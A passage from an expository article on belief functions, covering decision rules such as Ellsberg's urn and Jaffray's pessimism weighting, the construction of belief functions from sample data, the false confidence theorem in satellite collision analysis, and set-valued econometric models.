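The advantage of normalised plausibility is in combining evidence. *Two Theories of Probability* presents belief functions as extending the Bayesian rule of conditioning to a general rule for combining evidence. Denœux notes that normalised plausibility agrees with that rule, so combining two belief functions and then converting the result gives the same probability as converting them first and then combining the probabilities. For the two neighbours who report a fallen branch, both orders give 25/26, or about 0.962. With the pignistic probability, the order changes the result. It is 0.9 after one report, and combining two probabilities of 0.9 gives about 0.988, whereas converting the combined belief of 0.96 gives 0.98.

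The better method therefore depends on what the belief function represents. A person who reads the poll as bounds on probabilities should not use a conversion that can produce a probability outside the core. For independent testimony, normalised plausibility gives the same result as Bayes's theorem with equal prior probabilities. However, Denœux knows of no argument for basing decisions on normalised plausibility.

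Both methods bring back the problem of Sirius. They turn the vacuous belief function into equal probabilities, so life gets 1/2 under one division and 1/3 under the other. In the poll, we could divide votes for b into those cast by post and those cast in person. The mass on "a or b" then covers three states instead of two, and the silent voters' mass covers four. The pignistic probability of a falls from 0.467 to

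0.3 + 0.2/3 + 0.2/4 ≈ 0.417,

although nobody has learned anything about a. Smets's solution was to choose a "betting frame", a fixed list of possibilities, before converting. Denœux objects that there is not always a clear basis for this choice, and cites a result by Nic Wilson that shows how much can depend on it. Over all ways of subdividing the states, the pignistic value of a bet ranges between its lowest and highest expected values in the core.

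### The least expected utility

Decisions do not always require a conversion. A maxmin decision maker needs only an option's lowest expected utility over the core. If u(x) is the option's utility when x is the true state, the formula that gave the lowest average age of the voters' choices gives this as

Σ m(B) × (the lowest u(x) in B).

No allocation can do worse, because all of m(B) must go to states in B. Giving each mass to the worst state in its set produces this value. Replacing "lowest" with "highest" gives the greatest expected utility.

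The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in 1961 for which this calculation fits common choices and a single probability does not. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a ticket pays $90 if it has one of the colours on the ticket. The masses are 1/3 on red and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Counting utility in dollars, the tickets have these expected values:

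| Ticket | Least | Pignistic | Greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| black | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| red or yellow | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| black or yellow | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Many people prefer "red" to "black", and also "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If one probability p governed both choices, the first would require p(red) > p(black). The second would require p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), so p(black) > p(red), a contradiction. The pignistic probability makes a person indifferent in both cases, so it does not explain the choices either. The least expected utilities are consistent with both choices, since they are 30 for "red" against 0 for "black", and 60 for "black or yellow" against 30 for "red or yellow".

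The choices violate Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", which underlies the best-known argument for maximising expected utility with a single probability. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, a preference between them must not depend on what that result is. Here the two choices differ only in whether yellow wins. Jaffray and Wakker keep a weaker principle, which applies only when the evidence fixes the probability of the event. The evidence here does not fix the probability of yellow, so the weaker principle permits the choices. A Bayesian may still call them a mistake, since the fact that people choose this way is not evidence that they should.

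### Weighing the best and worst outcomes

Always assuming the worst is extreme, and Jaffray's theory of 1989 allows for less pessimistic people. It extends the standard axioms for preferences among gambles with known probabilities to gambles whose outcomes have masses. These axioms imply that the value of an option is a weighted sum over its sets of possible outcomes, with the masses as weights. A further axiom says that a set of outcomes is at least as good as another if its best and its worst outcome are both at least as good. The value of a set can then depend only on its best and worst outcomes, and the option is worth

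Σ m(B) × [α × (worst utility in B) + (1 − α) × (best utility in B)].

The number α measures pessimism, and it may vary with the two outcomes. With α = 1, the formula gives the lowest expected utility. For Ellsberg's urn, "black" is worth 60(1 − α) dollars and "red or yellow" is worth 30 + 60(1 − α). Both common choices follow if α is above 1/2. If α is 0.75, for example, the two tickets are worth $15 and $45.

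This theory does not depend on how anyone divides the possibilities, but as a result it can fail to prefer the better of two tickets. Suppose one ticket pays if there is life around Sirius, and another pays if there are planets, with or without life. The second ticket wins whenever the first does, and might also win when the first loses. In complete ignorance, each ticket might win and might lose, so the theory values them equally. Wakker considers such cases the most serious difficulty for decisions based on belief functions. Jaffray and Wakker defend the equal valuation as a consequence of using only objective information, and point out that the theory never strictly prefers the worse ticket.

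In a December 2025 paper, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko take all the outcomes into account, using a model they introduced in 2021. If an option could have k outcomes with utilities u₁, …, uₖ and nothing is known about their probabilities, its value is the "quasi-average"

φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₖ))/k),

where φ is an increasing function and φ⁻¹ reverses it. When there are several focal sets, the masses again serve as weights. A concave φ, such as the square root, expresses a dislike of unknown probabilities. With the square root, the outcomes $0 and $90 have a quasi-average of $22.50, so "black" is worth two thirds of that, $15. This is the same as in Jaffray's theory with α = 0.75. If a set contains only two outcomes, one can always choose α to make the two models agree.

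With three outcomes they can differ. Consider a bet that pays $100 for life around Sirius, nothing if there are no planets, and x dollars for planets without life. Jaffray's formula with α = 0.75 values it at $25 for every x from 0 to 100. The quasi-average with the square root gives:

| x | Jaffray, α = 0.75 | Quasi-average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.4 |
| 99 | 25 | 44.2 |
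| 100 | 25 | 25 |

The quasi-average changes with the middle prize, which seems right for x between 10 and 99. But raising x from 0 to 10 lowers the value of the bet, as does raising it from 99 to 100, because the model averages over distinct outcomes rather than states. When x is 0 or 100, there are only two distinct outcomes, each with weight one half. The model can therefore rank a bet strictly above one that is never worse and sometimes better, which Jaffray's theory rules out. Averaging over the three states would avoid this, but the value would again depend on how one divides the possibilities.

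Eichberger and Pasichnichenko use the model to put a price on information. One urn contains six green balls, three blue ones and one that could be either colour. A second contains two green balls, five blue ones and three that could be either. Someone picks one of the urns with equal chances, and a person wins a dollar for guessing which. Without further information, a guess is worth 50 cents. Suppose the person first sees the colour of a ball drawn from the chosen urn. If the ball is green, the first urn is the better guess, and the generalised rule of conditioning gives that urn a belief of 6/11 and leaves 23/99 uncommitted. The guess is then worth about 60 cents to someone who values a dollar with a completely unknown chance at 25 cents. A guess after a blue ball is worth about the same, so seeing the ball is worth about 10 cents.

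Ignorance can give the same information a negative value. Suppose there are ten more balls whose colours and urns are both unknown, and someone values an unknown chance of winning a dollar at only 10 cents. To this person, a guess is worth about 37 cents before seeing a ball, about 35 cents after seeing a green one and about 32 cents after seeing a blue one. They would therefore refuse to look even if it were free, which a Bayesian who maximises expected utility would never do.

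Denœux and Shenoy don't require every option to have a single value. In their theory, utilities are intervals, and a person's pessimism may be an interval too. Suppose that α for Ellsberg's urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. The ticket on black is then worth between $12 and $36, and the ticket on red is worth $30, so neither is better than the other. A person who has to take one must choose on some other basis.

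## Learning and testing compatibility from data

Most pollsters question only a sample of the population, and some answers may by chance be more common in the sample than in the population. A belief function that copies the sample's percentages may therefore be incompatible with the true percentages.

### A belief function from a sample

Denœux (2006), in *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions*, considers an urn with balls of several colours in unknown proportions. Someone draws n balls, putting each one back, and wants a belief function for the colour of the next ball. The true probability p of each colour is its share of the balls in the urn.

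No informative method can guarantee compatibility for every sample. However many red balls someone has drawn, the share of red in the urn could still be tiny, so only the vacuous belief function is certain to be compatible. Denœux therefore asks for compatibility in most samples:

P(Bel(A) ≤ p(A) for every event A) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is a small number chosen in advance, such as 0.05. Here p is fixed, and Bel varies from sample to sample. Denœux also requires Bel to converge to p as the sample grows. The construction has four steps.

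1. Count the number of draws N(x) that gave each colour x.
2. Compute a confidence interval from l(x) to u(x) for each colour's share. Denœux uses a method by the statistician Leo Goodman, whose intervals are all correct together in about 1 − α of samples. Their limits are

   (b + 2N(x) ± √(b² + 4bN(x)(n − N(x))/n)) / (2(n + b)),

   where b is a number from statistical tables that depends on α and on how many colours there are.
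3. Find the smallest probability L(A) that these intervals allow for each event A, using the earlier formula for states with lower and upper limits.
4. Apply the Möbius formula to L. With two or three colours, no mass is negative, so L is a belief function. With more colours, some masses may be negative. In that case, approximate L from outside by a belief function, as in the football example.

In Denœux's example, 100 draws give 20 black, 30 white and 50 red balls, and α is 0.01. The intervals are 10.9% to 33.9% for black, 18.6% to 44.6% for white and 35.9% to 64.1% for red. The masses are:

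| Colour of the next ball | Mass |
|---|---|
| black | 0.109 |
| white | 0.186 |
| red | 0.359 |
| black or white | 0.065 |
| black or red | 0.086 |
| white or red | 0.116 |
| any of the three | 0.079 |

Every draw had a clear colour, so the masses on larger sets come entirely from sampling error. The 99% is how often the method succeeds over many samples. For this sample, the true shares either lie in the core or they don't. The figure is approximate because Goodman's intervals rely on a large sample.

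Probabilities estimated from vague answers are imprecise because the answers are vague and because the sample is limited. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and Daniel, in *A Polyhedral Approach to Learning Belief Functions from Imprecise Data*, give an example with 30 observations. Ten establish state 1, eight establish state 2, seven establish state 3, three establish only "1 or 2", and two establish nothing. State 1 therefore occurred between 10 and 15 times. They use the smaller count to compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of state 1, and take its lower limit, 0.186, as a lower bound on that probability. They do the same for every other event. In this example the bounds form a belief function with a mass of 0.190 on S, the set of all states. The mass on S in the sample itself is 2/30, or about 0.067.

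Denœux's guarantee does not hold for this method. Each of the six bounds is too high in about 2.5% of samples, so we can be sure only that all six are correct in at least about 85% of samples. When the bounds do not form a belief function, Kratochvíl and colleagues choose a belief function that is at least as large as every bound. This makes the core smaller, so it can exclude the true probability even if all the bounds are correct.

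### Dempster's answer for a proportion

Dempster had already derived a belief function in 1966 for whether the next ball drawn is white. Suppose each draw has a hidden number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the ball is white exactly when this number is at most p, the share of white balls. After n draws, N of them white, p must be at least as large as the hidden number of every white ball and smaller than that of every other ball.

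The n hidden numbers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and the next hidden number is equally likely to fall into any of them. The next ball is white if that number falls into one of the N lowest gaps, and not white if it falls into one of the n − N highest. The remaining gap contains p, so a number there leaves the colour open. The masses are therefore N/(n + 1) on "white", (n − N)/(n + 1) on "not white" and 1/(n + 1) on both. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses a set of Bayesian priors, gives the same masses for one choice of its settings.

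For 9 white balls in 30 draws, the two methods give:

| Method | White | Not white | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denœux, α = 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.521 | 0.312 |
| Dempster | 0.290 | 0.677 | 0.032 |

Suppose the true share of white balls is 30%. Dempster's belief function is compatible with it only if N/31 is at most 0.3 and (30 − N)/31 is at most 0.7. Only N = 9 satisfies both conditions, and this count has a probability of about 16%. Denœux's function is compatible for every N from 5 to 13, which together have a probability of about 93%, slightly short of 95% because the sample is small. When Denœux simulated 100 samples of this kind, about 95% of the functions from the newer method were compatible, and most of Dempster's were not.

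Dempster's function is compatible less often as the sample grows, because its uncommitted mass shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 draws, it is compatible only if exactly 300 of the balls drawn are white, which happens in under 3% of samples. The function approaches the true probability, but it should not serve as a set of bounds.

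### False confidence

The colour of the next ball has a true probability, but a belief function can also describe a fixed unknown quantity θ, such as the share of white balls. The only probability distribution for θ that could be the true one assigns probability 1 to its actual value. A belief function is compatible with that distribution only if it gives belief 0 to every false claim about θ, which an informative method can seldom achieve. A more realistic aim is that false claims should rarely receive high belief.

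*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) proves that ordinary probabilities cannot achieve even this for every claim. The paper studies how operators estimate the risk that two satellites will collide. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) gives a simplified version. Let θ be the true displacement between the satellites in a plane. They collide if the length of θ is less than 2. Tracking gives a measured displacement y, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ in each direction. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, which treats all displacements alike, ends with a normal distribution for θ, centred on y with the same σ.

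The Bayesian probability of a collision is highest if y is zero, when it equals

1 − exp(−2²/(2σ²)).

If σ is 20, this is about 0.5%. So whatever the tracking data show, the Bayesian is at least 99.5% sure that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are on course to collide. Less accurate tracking raises this minimum further. Engineers call this effect "probability dilution".

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a method turns data X into a probability Q over the values of θ, with a density that has an upper limit. Choose any α and q between 0 and 1. Then for any true θ there is a set A that does not contain θ, but for which

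P(Q(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ q.

The proof starts with a small disc around θ. If the disc is small enough, Q gives it a probability of at most α for nearly all data. Since Q is additive, the region outside the disc then has a probability of at least 1 − α, although θ is not there. A belief function can avoid this by giving low belief to both the disc and the region outside it.

Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, acknowledges that false claims as broad as "θ is somewhere outside this tiny disc" are obvious cases, and that they are partly why most statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously. Martin also shows that the problem affects many ordinary claims about curved regions. For example, with σ = 1 and a true displacement of length 1, the claim that the length is greater than 1 is false, but its Bayesian probability is never below e^(−1/2),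 or about 0.61. Claims whose boundary is a straight line are basically safe.

The problem can be worse for ratios. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) considers two populations with means of 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio of the means is 10. Each sample has 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1. In more than 80% of cases, the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of at least 95% to the false claim that the ratio is more than 4 away from 10. The error in each mean is about 0.1, so the samples contain little information about the ratio and such confidence is hard to justify. The theorem proves only that some claims are affected, and *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) says the risk comes from not knowing which ones.

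### Valid beliefs

Ryan Martin, the statistician who is one of the theorem's three authors, calls a method valid if, for every claim A, every θ that makes A false and every α between 0 and 1,

P(Bel(A) > 1 − α) ≤ α.

A valid method gives a false claim a belief above 0.95 in at most 5% of samples, and a belief above 0.9 in at most 10%.

Denœux's requirement concerns the next draw and compares the belief in each event with that event's probability, at one chosen level of confidence. Validity concerns θ, which has no distribution, and compares beliefs with the truth at every level. If half the balls are red, a belief of 0.36 that the next ball is red is compatible with the true probability of 0.5, whatever colour is drawn. Validity depends on how often the method strongly supports false claims about the share of red balls.

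A 95% confidence region for θ provides a simple valid belief function, with mass 0.95 on the region and 0.05 on the set of all values. A false claim then has belief 0.95 only if it contains the whole region, in which case the region misses θ. This happens in at most 5% of samples.

*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews a method that uses all confidence levels at once. For each possible value t of θ, let π(t) be the chance that data generated with θ = t would fit t no better than the actual data do. The plausibility of a claim is the largest π(t) among the values that make it true, so the focal sets are nested. To see that the method is valid, suppose A is false but has belief above 1 − α. Then "not A" has plausibility below α. Since "not A" includes the true θ, π(θ) is also below α, and by the definition of π this happens in at most a fraction α of samples.

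For the satellites, with |y − t| as the distance between y and t,

π(t) = exp(−|y − t|²/(2σ²)).

If the measured distance is 5, the nearest displacement that would mean a collision is 3 away from y. The belief in a miss is therefore 1 − exp(−9/(2σ²)):

| σ | Bayesian probability of a miss | Valid belief in a miss | Valid belief in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0 |
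| 20 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0 |

As tracking becomes very poor, the valid belief in a miss falls towards zero, while the Bayesian probability of a miss rises again. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) finds a similar difference in a large set of NASA data on real encounters, where the usual collision probability is systematically lower than the corresponding figure from a statistical test of the distance between the satellites.

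Cunen, Hjort and Schweder avoid the problem in the satellite example without giving up additivity. They use a confidence distribution, a probability distribution for the distance whose intervals contain the true distance at their stated rate over repeated samples. For a measured distance of 5 and σ = 2.5, it assigns probability 0.222 to a collision and 0.778 to a miss. If the satellites are on course to collide, it assigns a miss a probability above 0.95 in at most 5% of cases. But they claim this protection only for statements about intervals, and the theorem still applies to other claims, such as that the distance lies outside some small interval.

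Validity alone is easy to achieve, because the vacuous belief function is valid for any data. Recent work is therefore about how informative a valid method can be. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) considers a stronger form of validity, which holds even if someone chooses the claim after seeing the data. For every method with this property, there is one with nested focal sets that also has it and is at least as informative, so the search for informative methods can be limited to those with nested focal sets.

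### The Bayesian reply

A commenter on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* finds nothing paradoxical in the theorem. Someone who knows nothing about two satellites should give a collision a low probability, because collisions are rare. Likewise, before someone fires a shot, it is reasonable to be almost certain that the bullet will miss any particular tiny circle, including the one someone later draws around the hole.

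*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes a related point more formally. If nature draws θ from the Bayesian's prior, the resulting probabilities are reliable over repeated sampling. The theorem instead holds θ fixed, which amounts to a true prior with all its probability on one value. Any prior that spreads its probability is then wrong. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) criticizes additive probability but agrees that there is no false confidence when the prior probabilities are real and belong to the model.

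The two sides count different cases. Suppose σ is 20 and the true displacements are spread evenly over a wide region. Of the encounters with a measured displacement near zero, about one in 200 ends in a collision, so the Bayesian is right to be 99.5% sure of a miss. But in every encounter that ends in a collision, the Bayesian was at least 99.5% sure of a miss. An operator who moves a satellite only if the probability of a collision exceeds 1% would never move one.

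A Bayesian can answer that the operator should choose the threshold by weighing the losses from a manoeuvre against those from a collision. This answer is convincing if past encounters support the prior, but weaker if the flat prior only represents ignorance, because the 99.5% then depends on an assumption nobody has evidence for. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced analysts use a high collision probability to identify dangerous encounters but do not treat a low one as a guarantee of safety.

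### Testing a theory with several equilibria

Economists often have a theory that implies a belief function, and want to know whether the data refute it. Suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a local market. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its own decision. Costs and demand differ between markets in ways that the economist cannot observe, but the theory predicts how common each situation is:

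| Equilibria | Share of markets |
|---|---|
| neither firm enters | 0.2 |
| both enter | 0.3 |
| only the first enters | 0.1 |
| only the second enters | 0.1 |
| either firm enters alone | 0.3 |

In the last row, each firm would profit if it entered alone, but both would lose money if both entered. There are two equilibria, and the theory does not predict which will occur. The hidden costs and demand therefore determine a set of outcomes, as in Dempster's multivalued mapping, and the shares are masses.

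If the theory is right, exactly 20% of markets have no entrant and exactly 30% have both firms. The first firm enters alone in between 10% and 10% + 30% = 40% of markets, and the second enters alone in the rest. Suppose the first firm is alone in 25% of markets. This fits the theory if the first firm enters in half of the markets in the last row. If it is alone in 45%, at least 5% of markets must contradict the theory.

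The mathematician Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that a distribution p can arise by choosing one outcome from each random set exactly when

p(A) ≥ the probability that the set lies inside A

for every closed set of outcomes A. With finitely many outcomes, this is the allocation theorem, but Artstein's result also covers infinitely many. Galichon and Henry introduced these inequalities to the econometrics of such models in 2011, according to *Set-Valued Control Functions* (2024).

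The masses usually depend on unknown quantities, such as how much a rival's entry reduces a firm's profit. Economists keep every value of these quantities for which the observed frequencies lie in the core. This set is "sharp", meaning that every value in it is consistent with the model and the frequencies. *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026) uses Artstein's theorem in this way for data in which some values are missing and others are known only within limits. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) applies the theorem to experiments such as a lottery that offers people a treatment they may refuse. The paper recovers a known test of the assumption that the lottery affects people only through the treatment.

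With a finite number of markets, the frequencies can lie slightly outside the core by chance. Suppose the first firm is alone in 430 of 1,000 markets, and the theory implies that this outcome has a 0.4 chance of being an equilibrium in each market. If the hidden conditions in different markets are independent, the number of markets where it is an equilibrium averages 400, with a standard deviation of about 15.5. The first firm can be alone only in those markets, so the chance that it is alone in 430 or more is at most about 3%.

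This calculation doesn't depend on how each market reaches one of its equilibria. Firms in neighbouring markets might copy one another, so the observed outcomes need not be independent even if the hidden conditions are. Epstein, Kaido and Seo (2016) developed a method that tests several inequalities together and allows for any such dependence. It uses a central limit theorem for belief functions, similar to the standard theorem that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal.

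### Which inequalities suffice

Four outcomes give 14 events to check, apart from the empty set and S. In the entry game, five are enough:

- "neither" has probability at least 0.2,
- "both" at least 0.3,
- "only the first" at least 0.1,
- "only the second" at least 0.1,
- "exactly one firm" at least 0.5.

The inequality for "neither firm or only the first", for example, follows from the inequalities for the two single outcomes, because no focal set connects these outcomes and the belief in the pair is therefore 0.2 + 0.1. But "exactly one firm" needs its own inequality, because in 30% of markets either firm could enter alone.

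Such reductions matter more with five firms, which have 32 possible outcomes and more than four billion events. *Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors* (2021) describes cases in which storing all the inequalities takes too much computer memory, although most are redundant. Galichon and Henry call a sufficient collection of events a "core determining class".

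*Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) uses a result by Luo, Ponomarev and Wang that the smallest such class depends only on which focal sets are possible, not on their masses. In the entry game, the same five events would suffice if the theory predicted that either firm could enter alone in 20% of markets instead of 30%, provided the other four focal sets kept some mass. An economist can therefore find the list once and reuse it while trying different values of the unknown quantities. The smallest class can still be large, with 32 inequalities in an example from *The Projection Solution to the Incidental Parameter Problem* (2026), which studies repeated observations of the same people or firms.
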